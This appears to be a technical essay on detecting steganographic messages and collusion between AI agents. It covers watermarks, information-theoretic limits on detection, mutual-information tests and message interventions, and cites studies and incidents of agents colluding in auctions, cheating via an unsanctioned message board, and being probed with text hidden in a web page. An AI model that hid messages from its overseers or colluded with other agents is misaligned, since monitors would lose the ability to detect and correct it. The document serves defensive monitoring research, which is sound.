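A watermark is a pattern that a provider adds to a model's text to recognise the text later. It resembles a hidden message with a one-bit payload, but it is much easier to detect because the detector has the key.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues published the best-known scheme in 2023. At each step, the software uses a secret key and the previous token to divide the vocabulary into a "green" list and a "red" list, then adds a fixed amount to the scores of the green tokens. If it adds 2 at a temperature of 1, each green token becomes about 7.4 (e²) times as likely relative to the red ones. If the green tokens together had half the probability, they now have 88%. The addition changes little when one token was already almost certain, so the share of green tokens in a whole text is lower than 88%.

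To test a text of *N* tokens, the detector counts the green ones, *G*, and compares them with the share γ that would be green by chance:

*z* = (*G* − γ*N*) / √(*N*γ(1 − γ)).

Suppose a detector finds 130 green tokens in a text of 200. By chance, half of the tokens, or 100, should be green, with a standard deviation of √50, or 7.07, so *z* is 30/7.07, or about 4.2. About one in 90,000 texts without the watermark would score that high.

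The calculation does not use the model's probabilities or the prompt. A writer who doesn't know the key will choose green tokens about half the time, whatever the subject and style, so the key alone tells the detector what innocent text should look like. (Repeated phrases are an exception, because the same pair of tokens always gets the same colour, so the detector should count each pair once.)

If the detector doesn't know the key and tries 10,000 candidates on a text with no watermark, the highest count will typically be about 127 green tokens, and there is about a 10% chance that at least one key will give 130 or more. A count of 130 is therefore weak evidence here, though it would be overwhelming if only one key had been tested. To keep the chance of a false alarm below 1% across all 10,000 keys, the detector must require at least 134 green tokens.

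Four more tokens is a small increase, but 10,000 is also a tiny number of keys. A 128-bit key has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible values, far too many to try. An unknown code between agents is even harder to find, because it may not use green and red lists at all. It might depend on the first letter of each sentence or the number of items in a list, and every rule the detector tries adds another chance of a false match.

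Watermarks can also cause false alarms in the token-probability tests. A green-list watermark changes the probabilities, so the baseline must include the watermark.

### Finding a watermark without its key

A detector that can query the model many times does not need the watermark key. *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks* (Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, 2024) presents tests that use only the model's replies to detect three families of watermark.

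Their test for green lists prompts the model to finish a sentence with a random word from a list of four fruits. It uses ten openings for the sentence and puts one of nine repeated digits just before the choice. A green-list watermark depends only on the last few tokens, so changing the digit can make the model choose a fruit much more or less often, in the same way for every opening. A model without a watermark may also choose one fruit more often than the others, but the digit should make little difference. The researchers collected 100 answers for each of the 90 combinations and shuffled the resulting table 10,000 times to see how often chance produced such a pattern. In their main results, the median p-value was at most 0.02 when the model had a green-list watermark and at least 0.12 when it did not.

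A second family is designed to leave the model's probabilities unchanged on average, so a single text reveals little. But it chooses tokens using a fixed list of secret random numbers, starting from a random place each time. With 256 starting places, 1,000 requests with the same prompt can produce at most 256 different answers, and produce about 251 on average. An ordinary model would give nearly 1,000 different answers if they are long enough. With 2,048 starting places, the expected number is about 791. The median p-value was below 10⁻¹⁰⁰ for the shorter list and at most about one in 500,000 for the longer one. The third family does not apply the watermark when the same few tokens have appeared recently, so the test compares the model's choices before and after this happens.

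At GPT-4o's prices at the time, the tests cost less than $3, $0.30 and $0.10 respectively. None found a watermark in GPT-4, Claude 3 or Gemini 1.0 Pro, though a provider could have used a scheme outside these families.

A developer who suspects that an agent is using a code can use this approach by running the same prompt many times and varying one detail that should not matter. The watermark tests work so well because nearly every reply contains a watermark, but a code that an agent uses only with a certain partner will not show up unless the test includes whatever triggers it.

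### Asking a language model whether a text looks suspicious

The simplest method is to ask a language model whether the text contains a hidden message. Anwar and colleagues object that hidden content need not look odd. They also note that odd wording can be harmless, citing a passage of reasoning from OpenAI's o3 whose unusual words might be a code or just a quirk.

Few published studies measure how well a judge performs with no examples and no training. The judges reading the blackjack transcripts did badly until they had seen examples of the signals. Yan and colleagues describe a 2024 detector in which ChatGPT sees up to 32 labelled texts before judging a new one.

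Training a model to detect payloads helps, but not enough for routine monitoring. In *Towards Next-Generation Steganalysis*, a version of Llama with 7 billion parameters, trained to spot one hiding scheme in tweets, was right about 80% of the time. With its best instructions it caught 83% of the texts with payloads, but its precision implies that it also flagged about 22% of the texts without them. A flag therefore multiplies the odds of a payload by less than four. Results also depended on how the instructions were worded, and one version made the models give unusable answers. These models were small by current standards, and a current one would probably notice more. But even a very capable reader would have to count words to detect that the use of a synonym had shifted from 55% to 50%.

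Probabilities also accounted for most of the performance of Dimgba and Williams's detector. One of its 17 measurements was a model's yes-or-no judgement of whether the answer addressed the prompt. Across all three kinds of payload, and without the scanner for invisible characters, the full set had an AUROC of 0.897. The ten measurements based on each scoring model's probabilities had an AUROC of 0.891 on their own.

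Asking a model to judge a text may be more useful for explaining an alarm than for raising one. If a statistical test has flagged a text, the model can identify a quoted poem or a list of product names that could account for the unusual words.

### When the detector doesn't have the prompt

A missing prompt can make innocent text look very odd. Suppose a message mentions the Lisbon office. If the prompt was about that office, "Lisbon" might have a probability of 1 in 4, or 2 bits of surprisal. Without the prompt, the probability might be 1 in 10,000, or 13.3 bits. The missing prompt alone adds about 11 bits, as much as the payload in the three-word example would add over about 18 choices.

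When agents belong to different organisations, a platform usually can't see their prompts. It can still score the control runs without prompts, so that those scores contain the same kind of error. The threshold will then allow for the missing prompts, but the scores will be noisier. If the noise doubles, the detector needs about four times as much text to reach the same *z*. Names and technical terms cause much of this noise, so it may help to leave them out and score only common words that have obvious alternatives.

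Even a detector that has the prompt may compute the wrong probabilities. Yan and colleagues note that hosted models can give different probabilities for the same prompt, and software can split the same text into tokens in more than one way. The operator can avoid the second problem by logging the token IDs as well as the text.

A detector can also miss a payload because it has the entire prompt. Suppose an agent's private instructions tell it to write "at your earliest convenience" when it wants a partner to lose the bid. If the detector runs the model with those instructions, the phrase will have a high probability and the message will look ordinary. The detector should therefore score the message both with and without the suspect instructions. Innocent instructions also affect an agent's wording, so the detector should make the same comparison for them and check whether the suspect instructions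 make an unusually large difference.

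## How much text a test needs, and when no test on text can work

The synonym payloads that Dimgba and Williams's detector missed probably left too little evidence for any test to detect them. Information theory limits how well any possible test can do.

### The ceiling on every test

*An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography* (Cachin, 2000) treats detection as a hypothesis test of whether a text is innocent or contains a payload. It measures security by D, the relative entropy between the distributions of innocent text and text with a payload. A hiding scheme is ε-secure if D is at most ε, and perfectly secure if D is zero.

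Suppose a test flags innocent texts at a rate α and texts with a payload at a rate η. The limit on η follows in three steps:

1. An alarm is a yes-or-no summary of the text, and summarising data can't increase relative entropy. The relative entropy between an alarm rate of α and an alarm rate of η is therefore at most D.
2. That relative entropy is also at least 2(η − α)² nats. It starts at zero when the second rate, *p*, equals α. As *p* moves towards η, it grows at the rate (*p* − α) / (*p*(1 − *p*)), which is at least 4(*p* − α) because *p*(1 − *p*) never exceeds 1/4. Adding up this growth gives 2(η − α)².
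3. So 2(η − α)² is at most D, which means that

η ≤ α + √(D/2).

For a fair coin and one that lands heads 55% of the time, D is about 0.005 nats per flip and √(D/2) is about 0.05, so no test on one flip can have a detection rate more than about 5 percentage points above its false-positive rate. A test that flags every head reaches this limit, with 50% false positives and 55% detection.

One flip is much less useful under a strict false-positive limit. A test with a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000 can flag only one head in every 500, so it catches the loaded coin 0.11% of the time. The formula gives an upper limit of 5.1% here. Using the first step without the simplification in the second gives a tighter limit of about 0.8%.

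### How evidence adds up

The relative entropy of independent flips adds up, so the limit on a test's gain over chance grows with the square root of the number of flips. The limit is 5 points for one flip and 50 points for 100. At 400 flips it reaches 100 points, so the formula no longer rules anything out. Even then, the best possible test with a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000 detects the loaded coin only about 14% of the time.

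The best test for this coin simply counts heads. The number of flips it needs is approximately

*n* = [(3.09 σ₀ + *z* σ₁) / δ]²,

where δ is the bias, 0.05, and σ₀ and σ₁ are the standard deviations of a single flip of the fair and loaded coins, both about 0.5. The 3.09 sets the false-positive rate at 1 in 1,000. The value of *z* is 0 for an even chance of detection and 1.64 for a 95% chance.

| Chance of heads | Flips for 50% detection | Flips for 95% detection |
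|---|---|---|
| 60% | about 240 | about 550 |
| 55% | about 950 | about 2,200 |
| 52.5% | about 3,800 | about 9,000 |
| 51% | about 24,000 | about 56,000 |

Halving the bias quadruples the number of flips needed. Tightening the false-alarm limit from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million only raises the 2,200 flips to about 4,100. These figures are for a test with a fixed length, not a sequential one.

The numbers are nearly the same for a writer who normally picks one of two synonyms 55% of the time, if a hidden message makes the split even. If a text offers one such choice every ten words, 2,200 choices require about 22,000 words. In an answer with only 25 choices, the best test has roughly a 0.5% chance of detecting the message.

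Ghanem calculates that a limit of 0.005 nats per decision keeps any test within 5 percentage points of chance. If the monitor makes one decision about a whole session, that limit applies to the whole session. Over 10,000 choices, it allows an average bias of only 0.05 percentage points.

George, Chen and Varshney (2021), in *Limits of Detecting Extraterrestrial Civilizations*, describe SETI as a similar problem, in which the searcher fixes a limit on false alarms and then minimises misses. With enough repeated data, the miss rate falls exponentially, at a speed that depends on relative entropy. For the loaded coin, the miss rate is 5% at about 2,200 flips, 0.8% at 3,000 and about 1 in 30,000 at 5,000. George and colleagues also find that an alien transmitter needs much less power to be detectable than to communicate, because detection only requires answering a yes-or-no question. A monitor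 can likewise become confident that a payload exists without being able to read it.

More data helps only if the test measures something that the payload changes. In *Don't Judge an Agent by Its Messages*, Pandey, Duttagupta and colleagues (2026) had a small language model read synthetic incident records and write short messages, which a receiver used to choose one of 16 routes. In tampered runs, the messages also leaked one private bit from the record. A monitor designed for that exact kind of tampering had an AUROC of 0.645 on single messages and 0.972 on groups of 16. Monitors that relied on message structure, character patterns or surprisal scored between 0.49 and 0.50, which is no better than guessing.

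### The square-root law

A sender can also hide a payload in only some of the available choices. Suppose a text has *n* synonym choices and *m* of them each carry one hidden bit. Each of these *m* choices has an even split instead of the usual 55–45. On average, the writer's favourite word appears 0.05*m* times fewer than it should. Chance alone makes the count vary by about 0.5√*n*. The shift, measured in units of chance variation, is therefore

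0.05*m* / (0.5√*n*) = 0.1 × *m*/√*n*.

So the chance of detection depends on *m*/√*n*. At a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000, it reaches 50% at these payloads:

| Choices in the text | Payload (bits) | Bits per choice |
|---|---|---|
| 950 | 950 | 1 |
| 95,000 | 9,500 | 0.1 |
| 9.5 million | 95,000 | 0.01 |

Under the square-root law of steganography, a hundred times as much text can hide only ten times as large a payload at the same risk of detection. Ker (2010), in *Capacity of (Imperfect) Stegosystems*, proves this for covers made of independent random bits, when payload bits have a different chance of being 1 from the rest. Let *m* be the number of payload bits and *n* the total number of bits. If *m*/√*n* grows without limit, a test that counts ones becomes arbitrarily accurate. If *m*/√*n* shrinks towards zero, so does the total relative entropy, which is proportional to *m*²/*n*.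 The highest detection rate any test can achieve then falls towards its false-positive rate, which is no better than guessing.

Under the square-root law, a monitor that knows the baseline and keeps collecting text will eventually catch a sender who hides bits imperfectly at any constant rate. When the text doubles in length, *m* doubles but √*n* grows by only 41%, so the evidence keeps building. Ghanem argues that black-box detection is infeasible below some hidden rate. That may be true in practice for a fixed amount of text, but the law implies no such threshold when the monitor can keep collecting more.

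A test that would eventually detect the hidden messages may still do so too late. If agents rig 100 auctions using three hidden bits for each, they send only 300 bits in total. Even if every synonym choice carries one of those bits, so that no innocent choices weaken the evidence, the best test has only about a 9% chance of catching them at a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000.

The law also holds for covers in which each symbol depends on the one before it, and Ker conjectures that it extends to sources whose dependence on the past fades exponentially. Language-model text may not meet this condition, since Scheibner and colleagues found that text up to about 10,000 characters back still helps with prediction. The experimental evidence comes from images. Ker, Pevný and colleagues (2008), in *The square root law of steganographic capacity*, tested three real hiding methods against four detectors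 and found close agreement with the law.

A similar law applies across many messages. Ker, in *Batch Steganography and Pooled Steganalysis*, found that the secure payload grows only with the square root of the number of covers, and that spreading a payload across all of them is often not safest for the sender. A monitor that only averages its scores might miss a payload hidden in a few messages, so it should also check whether a few scores are unusually high. In 2010, Ker still listed finding good ways to combine such scores as an open problem.

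If the monitor knows which choices carry the payload, the sender can no longer rely on the square-root law for protection. The monitor can ignore the other choices, so about 950 payload-carrying choices give it an even chance of detection, however much other text surrounds them.

### When the baseline is uncertain

More text can make a test worse if the baseline is slightly wrong. Suppose a monitor expects innocent agents to choose a word 50% of the time, but they actually choose it 51% of the time. After about 24,000 choices, an innocent agent has an even chance of triggering the alarm. The monitor can avoid this by ignoring shifts of one percentage point or less, but then agents can send hidden messages indefinitely if they keep their shifts that small.

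In *The Square Root Law in Stegosystems with Imperfect Information* (2010), Ker points out that the usual results depend on who knows the innocent distribution exactly. Perfect hiding is possible if the sender knows it, and the square-root law applies if only the detector knows it. Ker derives a parallel law for a detector with imperfect knowledge.

Variation among innocent agents can limit a test much more than the amount of data does. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Collusion with Competitive Marginals*, studied 77,684 bids from 39 bidders over 24 days of auctions on the Ethereum blockchain. They measured the correlation between the unexplained parts of two bidders' bids. Many pairs that they treated as honest were so strongly correlated that a test with 5% false positives had to ignore any correlation below a floor of 0.50 to 0.81. That floor was 20 to 32 times the threshold that sampling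 error alone would require, and longer records did not lower it.

### Seeing only part of the traffic

If a monitor sees a random fraction ρ of the messages, and each message adds its own share of evidence, the relative entropy available falls from D to ρD. Ghanem gives the resulting ceiling:

η ≤ α + √(ρD/2).

If a monitor sees only a quarter of the messages, the upper limit on how much better than chance it can do is half what it would be if it saw them all. To collect the 2,200 choices in the earlier example, it has to wait until the agents have made about 8,800.

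This calculation doesn't hold when messages depend on each other. If agents send the same message four times, one copy contains all the evidence. In other cases, half the traffic may contain no evidence. For example, if two coins each land heads half the time but always match each other, someone watching only one coin will never see anything wrong. Someone watching both will be suspicious after ten flips, because two independent fair coins match ten times in a row only once in 1,024 tries.

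Xu and colleagues prove the same result for bidding agents. If each colluding agent keeps the distribution of bids it would have under competition, and only the relation between the agents' bids changes, a test on one agent's record has a detection rate equal to its false-positive rate. Xu and colleagues also simulated eight bidders, two of them colluding, and tested one bidder's record with a combination of six statistics. At a nominal false-positive rate of 5%, this test flagged only 2% of cases, even after 20,000 rounds with the two colluders perfectly coordinated. A test that compared pairs of bidders detected 100% of cases on the same data.

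The result holds only if the shared random part of the bids is new in every round. If it persists from one round to the next, each agent's bids become correlated over time, and a monitor can detect that in one agent's record. Otherwise, a firm that has only its own agent's record can't detect the coordination.

### Perfect and computational security

When D is zero, the ceiling becomes η ≤ α, so every test flags texts with a payload at most as often as innocent ones. More text doesn't help because the total relative entropy is still zero. This holds only if the whole conversation matches the innocent distribution, not just each message on its own. Pandey and colleagues give the example of two message bits that are each random but always equal, a pattern a monitor can detect by comparing them.

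Perfect security requires the sender to know the cover distribution exactly. In Quanta Magazine's *Secret Messages Can Hide in AI-Generated Media*, Cachin calls this infeasible for text written by people, and Jessica Fridrich, who studies hidden data in digital media, says nobody will ever have an exact model of such media. A language model, however, computes the probability of every token, and in 2023 researchers proved that perfect security is possible for machine-generated content.

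Even then, the text is only indistinguishable from the output of one model with a particular prompt and settings. A monitor with good reason to expect a different model or a human writer can still notice the difference. Fridrich writes that everything depends on what will be typical. Ker also asks how anyone could know that a real scheme is perfect, so a sender's claim of perfect security is no reason for a monitor to stop testing.

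*Provably Secure Steganography* (Hopper, Langford and von Ahn, 2002) defines a weaker kind of security that is enough against a monitor with limited computing power. The monitor can draw as many innocent samples as it has time for. It then receives either innocent messages or messages with a payload and has to decide which. The scheme is secure if no feasible computation can tell the two apart more than negligibly better than chance. The relative entropy may be above zero, so a monitor with unlimited computing power might still succeed by trying every possible key.

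Hopper and colleagues' proof needs three assumptions:

- One-way functions exist. These are functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and much of modern cryptography depends on them.
- The sender can sample perfectly from the innocent distribution, given everything already sent. This includes drawing several independent continuations from the same point.
- The cover is unpredictable enough that no possible next block of it has a probability of one half or more.

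Hopper and colleagues call the sampling assumption the weakest point of their schemes. A person may not be able to produce several independent versions of a message, and a monitor could exploit that. Lysyanskaya and Meyerovich, in *Provably Secure Steganography with Imperfect Sampling*, say that real schemes often fail because of invalid assumptions about sampling, and that knowing too little about what came before can have catastrophic results. Hopper and colleagues also include timestamps in the cover, so a message with ordinary wording fails their definition of security if it arrives at an unusual time.

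Vaikuntanathan and Zamir (April 2026) show that hidden messages can also be impossible to detect in conversations between AI agents, so reading transcripts cannot by itself rule out hidden coordination.

### What a monitor can do instead

A monitor can sometimes remove a payload that it can't detect. Pandey and colleagues replaced each message with a standard form that contained only the route. The receiver made the same decisions as before, but the message could now reveal at most 0.028 bits about the private bit.

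Access to an agent's private inputs can also make detection possible again. Pandey and colleagues consider messages that contain the correct route and one extra digit, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The digit may be random, or it may equal a private bit in the sender's record. The messages have the same distribution in both cases, so even a monitor that knows the correct route can't tell them apart. An auditor who also knows the private bit can do so with 75% accuracy from one message. Random digits would match the bit ten times in a row with a probability of only 1 in 1,024. This check fails if the sender and receiver use a fresh secret key to disguise the bit, because the digit then looks unrelated to it.

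A monitor with a good baseline can detect imperfect hiding more reliably by collecting more text. If the hiding is perfectly or computationally secure, the monitor needs evidence from outside the text, such as the agents' actions or internal activity.

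## Testing whether agents' messages and actions are linked

A hidden message that matters must change what its recipient does, even if it leaves no trace in the text. If two suppliers' agents have secretly agreed who will win each round of an auction, one agent's bid must depend on information the other sent. A monitor can look for that dependence without decoding the messages. The monitor needs data from many rounds, because an agent that loses one round may simply have bid too high.

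### Mutual information between wording and action

Suppose agent A ends each public note with "soon" or "shortly", and agent B then bids high or low. The mutual information between the phrase *X* and the bid *Y* is

I(*X*;*Y*) = Σ *p*(*x*, *y*) log₂ [*p*(*x*, *y*) / (*p*(*x*)*p*(*y*))].

With two possible phrases, it can be at most 1 bit. Suppose that over 200 rounds each phrase and each bid occurs half the time, and that "shortly" goes with a high bid and "soon" with a low one in 120 rounds, or 60%. The mutual information is then

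0.6 × log₂(0.6/0.5) + 0.4 × log₂(0.4/0.5) = 0.029 bits per round.

This adds up to less than 6 bits over the whole record. Without a link, the expected number of matches is about 100, give or take 7, and the probability of an imbalance this large in either direction is about 1 in 200.

That is weaker evidence than it looks, because a monitor that doesn't know the code has to try many features, such as the greeting, the last digit of the price or the delay before a bid. With 100 unrelated features, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will show a link this strong. To keep the chance of a false alarm below 1% across all 100, the monitor must require at least 128 matches.

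Another option is to pick the most promising feature from the first 200 rounds and test only that one on 200 new rounds. Because the first rounds fix the direction of the link, 117 matches in the new rounds are enough to keep the false-alarm rate within 1%. A feature that truly matches the action 60% of the time would pass this test about 70% of the time.

Estimates of mutual information tend to be too high. With *r* phrases, *c* possible actions and *N* rounds, chance alone adds about

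(*r* − 1)(*c* − 1) / (2*N*) nats.

With two phrases and two bids over 200 rounds, this bias is only 0.004 bits. With five of each, it is 0.058 bits, twice the value in the example, even when the phrases and bids are not linked. Ghanem proposes estimating mutual information with a neural network. These estimates have a similar bias, so Ghanem compares them with estimates from control runs instead of with zero.

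Ghanem's test links an agent's output to an outcome that colluders would care about, such as who won the round. It can therefore also detect coordination through content, where an agent signals by choosing which true facts to mention and may use no odd wording.

### Shuffling the agents' identities

A permutation test uses the data itself to work out what chance would produce. In Ghanem's version, the null hypothesis is that the agents are interchangeable, so it makes no difference to the outcome which agent wrote which message. The monitor first measures the link, *g*, with the true identities. It then shuffles the identities many times, measures the link again each time, and calculates

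*z* = (*g* − μ) / σ,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the shuffled results. If the shuffled records average 100 matches with a standard deviation of 7, the 120 matches in the example give a *z* of about 2.9.

The smallest p-value the test can give depends heavily on how the monitor shuffles. If the monitor relabels the agents once for the whole record, it has only 28 pairs to compare when there are eight agents. Even the most strongly linked pair can then rank no higher than first out of 28, which gives a p-value of 3.6%.

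Shuffling separately within each round gives far more arrangements, but it mixes up the agents' habits. A supplier with low costs may win often and also like to use the word "shortly". Shuffling within rounds breaks this harmless link, so the test may give a false positive. Shuffling one agent's messages among its own rounds keeps its habits intact, but a gradual trend can then look like a link, for example if A becomes more formal over the year while B becomes more expensive. A link that stands out under both kinds of shuffle is more convincing.

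Ghanem combines these two tests with measures of unusual wording, timing and tool use. A classifier merges the results into one score, and control runs set the threshold. Ghanem hopes that a code that avoids one measure will show up in another. Ghanem also plans to test the detector against agents that keep changing their code in response to it, and to record how quickly its performance declines. An earlier detector, *Audit the Whisper*, also relies on mutual information, but Ghanem notes that its evaluation covered a fixed family of codes and no tools. Ghanem's paper contains no measured results, so it's unclear how much better the combined detector would be.

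### Agents that saw the same information

The biggest problem for all these tests is that agents can act alike because they know the same things. Suppose both suppliers' agents read the daily steel price. When it rises, A writes "shortly" 72% of the time, perhaps because deliveries slow down, and B bids high 72% of the time. When it falls, they choose "soon" and a low bid equally often. They never communicate, yet their choices match 60% of the time:

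0.72² + 0.28² ≈ 0.60.

The mutual information is again about 0.029 bits per round. Collecting more data makes this problem worse, because the link is real and a larger sample gives stronger evidence of it.

*We found a Chinese fleet* (Eicher, Elasky and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case of agents behaving alike without apparent communication. In late September and early October 2026, a large group of agents hosted on Tencent's cloud platform tried over 2,600 times to get data out of Amap, a Chinese map service. The investigators found no evidence that the agents coordinated in real time. They attribute the similar behaviour to shared goals and presumably shared architectures, and call the group a "fleet" to distinguish it from a swarm that coordinates explicitly.

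Two agents can produce the same random-looking string without having been in contact, because copies of the same model share habits from training. One example is the passwords that Claude kept repeating in Irregular's test.

Even when agents communicate, their messages may not explain their behaviour. In the Hugging Face incident, about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, according to Redwood Research. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* points out that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already exploring ways to cheat. Agents that read the board would therefore cheat more than other agents even if the messages had no effect on them.

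One remedy is to compare only rounds in which the agents had the same information, *Z*. The conditional mutual information is

I(*X*;*Y*|*Z*) = Σ *p*(*x*, *y*, *z*) log₂ [*p*(*x*, *y*|*z*) / (*p*(*x*|*z*)*p*(*y*|*z*))].

In the steel example it is zero, because A's phrase doesn't help predict B's bid any further once the monitor knows the price. A permutation test can make the same correction by shuffling A's messages only among rounds with the same price movement. Shuffling identities within each round also works if every supplier saw the price and reacted to it in the same way, because the other suppliers' phrases will follow the price too. It doesn't work if only A and B saw the price.

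Conditioning requires a record of what the agents knew, and a platform usually can't see their private prompts. It also leaves less data for each comparison. If the monitor divides 200 rounds among 20 kinds of news, chance alone adds about 0.07 bits to the estimate, more than twice the link in the example. The monitor should condition only on information that existed before the message. If A hides a code in a shared file and the monitor treats that file as background, the correction will remove the link the monitor was looking for.

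### Giving one agent a random secret

A developer who runs the agents can design the test to rule out shared information. Before each round, the developer flips a coin, tells A that its costs are high or low depending on the result, and tells nobody else. If B's bids follow the coin, the information must have reached B. In this setup, the 120 matches out of 200 are evidence of communication, because no common source of news could have produced them.

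The link also gives a lower limit on the size of the payload. B cannot act on more information than it received, so if its bids share 0.029 bits per round with A's secret, it must have received at least that much. The true payload may be much larger, since B may ignore most of it or use it later.

The information may have travelled openly, though. A's published bid will usually reveal something about its costs, and B may legitimately respond to that bid. The monitor must therefore condition on the bid, or choose a secret that A has no legitimate reason to reveal through it. But if the secret is a random number with no bearing on the auction, colluding agents have no reason to share it either, so a negative result is only weak evidence against collusion.

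### Whether anyone is listening

Researchers who train agents to develop their own languages have had to work out when the agents are really communicating. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes "positive signaling", in which a message depends on what the sender observes or does, from "positive listening", in which a message changes the receiver's behaviour. Most measures at the time tested only for positive signaling.

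In the main experiment, two agents exchanged messages and then each chose an action in a game whose payoffs changed every round. The messages predicted the sender's own next action, with mutual information of about 0.20 nats in games with two actions, 0.51 with four and 0.54 with eight. For random messages, it was close to zero.

The researchers then trained new agents whose messages they replaced with random ones before delivery, so nothing the sender wrote could affect the receiver. The senders' original messages still predicted their actions about as well, at 0.20, 0.49 and 0.60 nats. This was because the same layers of the neural network produced both the message and the action, so the message contained information about the action. When separate networks produced them, the values fell to between 0.02 and 0.12.

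A language model also produces its messages and actions with the same network, so a similar accidental link seems possible. An agent about to bid low might word its notes differently even if no other agent responds to the difference.

To measure listening, Lowe and colleagues change the message while keeping the rest of the situation fixed, and record how the receiver's action probabilities respond. For one situation, the causal influence is

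Σ *p*(*m*) *p*(*a*|*m*) log₂ [*p*(*a*|*m*) / *p*(*a*)],

where the sum covers every message *m* and action *a*. They then average it over many situations. If B lets A win 70% of the time after one message and 30% after another, and the two messages are equally common, the influence is 0.119 bits.

A monitor has to measure influence within each auction before averaging across auctions. If the two agents reverse their code in every second auction, a monitor that pools all the auctions will find that B concedes half the time after either message, so the mutual information is zero. The influence within each auction is still 0.119 bits. Lowe and colleagues give a similar example, in which the receiver's best response depends on the payoffs, so a measure that ignores the payoffs shows no link even though the receiver listens to every message.

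In their own experiment, changing the message had almost no effect in 89% of the games with two actions and in at least 98% of the larger ones. The agents could already see the payoffs, and the messages added little to help them predict each other's choices.

*Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era*, a 2020 survey, repeats the group's conclusion that high causal influence is both necessary and sufficient for listening. But the experiment measured influence only on the receiver's next action, so an agent that reads an instruction now and follows it ten rounds later would appear not to be listening. For longer interactions, Lowe and colleagues suggest sampling a few alternative messages from the sender and tracking the receivers over several steps. Sampling is also more practical for language models, which have far too many possible messages to try one by one.

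### Cutting, delaying and rewording messages

With real agents, the simplest intervention is to block a message and see whether the receiver behaves differently. But cooperating agents are supposed to influence each other, and they will usually do worse if someone cuts them off. Lowe and colleagues add that a neural network may fail when its input suddenly looks unfamiliar, even if the missing messages contained nothing useful. A monitor can learn more by changing only one aspect of a message at a time:

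| Intervention | What it removes | Innocent reason for a change in behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Block the message | Everything | The receiver needed the open content |
| Substitute a message from a comparable run | Anything specific to this run | The new content doesn't fit the task |
| Reword it but keep the meaning | Signals in wording and format | The new version lost a relevant detail |
| Delay it by a random amount | Signals in timing | It arrived too late to be useful |

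If the coordination disappears after careful rewording, the wording probably carried the message. If it continues, the agents may still be communicating through the meaning of what they write. Ghanem cites work showing that some steganographic collusion survives paraphrasing, so continued coordination doesn't rule out collusion.

These comparisons can take many rounds. To detect a fall in matches from 60% to 50%, with a 1% false-positive rate and a 95% detection rate, a monitor needs about 770 rounds with the original messages and another 770 with the altered ones. It can reduce these numbers by restarting both versions from the same saved state. If it can read the receiver's action probabilities, it doesn't have to estimate them from repeated choices.

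Kaur, Chari and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Transcript*, use this kind of matched comparison. Their agents bid in simulated auctions and pass each other internal numerical states instead of text. For each decision, the monitor compares the receiver's bid probabilities with those from a control in which the state was blocked or replaced by a neutral one. The score is

max(0, E_control[bid] − E_suspect[bid]) + 5 × D(suspect‖control).

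Here E is the average bid and D is the relative entropy between the two sets of bid probabilities. The first part responds only when the message lowers the average bid, which is the harmful direction in this auction, while the second responds to any change in the bid probabilities. Suppose an agent would normally bid 90, 100 or 110 with equal probability, but after a message it bids 100 in 80% of cases and each of the others in 10%. The average is still 100, so the first part is zero, but the relative entropy is 0.46 nats.

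On its own, this score had an average AUROC of 0.81 across four models, ranging from 0.74 to 0.99. The collusion it had to detect included plain-text collusion as well as collusion through the private channel. With the private channel, colluding agents made low bids 17 to 63 percentage points more often than independent ones. But the independent agents also had no instruction to collude, so this difference combines the effects of the instruction and the message. Comparing the colluding agents with agents that had the same instruction but whose messages were blocked would separate the two effects. Kaur and colleagues prefer blocked messages as the control for their score.

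The experiment was also easier than a search for an unknown code. Kaur and colleagues optimised the private signal to produce low bids and told the receiver to work out its strategic intent. Agents that developed a code by themselves might respond to it less strongly and less consistently.

### Talk of colluding and collusive action

Agents sometimes discuss a plan and then don't carry it out. *Colosseum* measures talk and action separately in groups of agents that divide up work, such as software tickets. A language model rates the agents' conversations for collusion on a scale from 0 to 5. The framework measures action by each agent's regret, which is how much more reward the agent could have earned by changing only its own choice. An agent that takes a task worth 6 points when it could have had one worth 10 has a regret of 4. The coalition's advantage is the average regret of the other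 agents minus the average regret of its members, so it is positive when members come closer, on average, to the best reward they could have earned than the other agents do.

The researchers gave two randomly chosen agents a private channel, without telling them to collude or hinting at it, and repeated this with 19 models. The channel reliably changed what the agents wrote, raising the conversation score by an average of 0.51 points (95% confidence interval 0.35 to 0.71). The coalition's advantage, which reflects what the agents did, rose by 0.31, but the interval ran from −0.52 to 1.19, so the channel may have had no effect on their actions.

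The advantage increased for 11 of the 19 models, which is only weak evidence that the channel had an effect. If the channel had no effect and each model's advantage were equally likely to rise or fall, it would rise for 11 or more models about a third of the time. When the researchers told the two agents to maximise their joint reward, the advantage increased for 15 models. Under the same assumptions, it would rise for 15 or more only about 1% of the time.

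GPT-4.1-mini may be an exception. In 50 paired runs, the private channel raised the coalition's advantage by 2.18 (interval 0.07 to 4.30). The researchers chose this model because it had already shown a large increase, so the result needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

Models whose conversations became more collusive did not tend to show larger increases in collusive action. The correlation between the two changes was −0.24 without instructions to collude and −0.14 with them, and neither was statistically significant. With only 19 models, a moderate correlation in either direction remains possible. These correlations also compare different models, so they don't show whether a given model acts more collusively in the runs where it talks more collusively, which is what matters most for monitoring.

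*Colosseum* uses the term "collusion on paper" for agents that plan to collude but don't follow through. Kimi K2 agents told to collude did not take the better tasks available to them, even when they moved first. A monitor that only reads transcripts would flag these agents along with ones that did real damage, while one that only measures outcomes would miss the attempt.

A private channel also gives two agents more room to plan, and *Colosseum* can't fully separate this from the effect of secrecy. Giving the same two agents an extra public channel would be a useful control. If they gained just as much from it, secrecy would not explain the gain.

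### Probing agents from outside

An outside investigator who can't rerun the agents may still be able to send them something and watch for a response. Eicher and colleagues did this in October 2026, while the fleet on Tencent Cloud was still active. They had published a preliminary report about the fleet on 4 October, and a message in one of the agents' online drop boxes then suggested that agents had found out about it. The researchers added text to the report that human readers could not see but an agent's web tool would pick up, advertising a service that would fetch web data on request. They ran the service themselves with the help of a Claude agent, and used it to question any agent that made contact.

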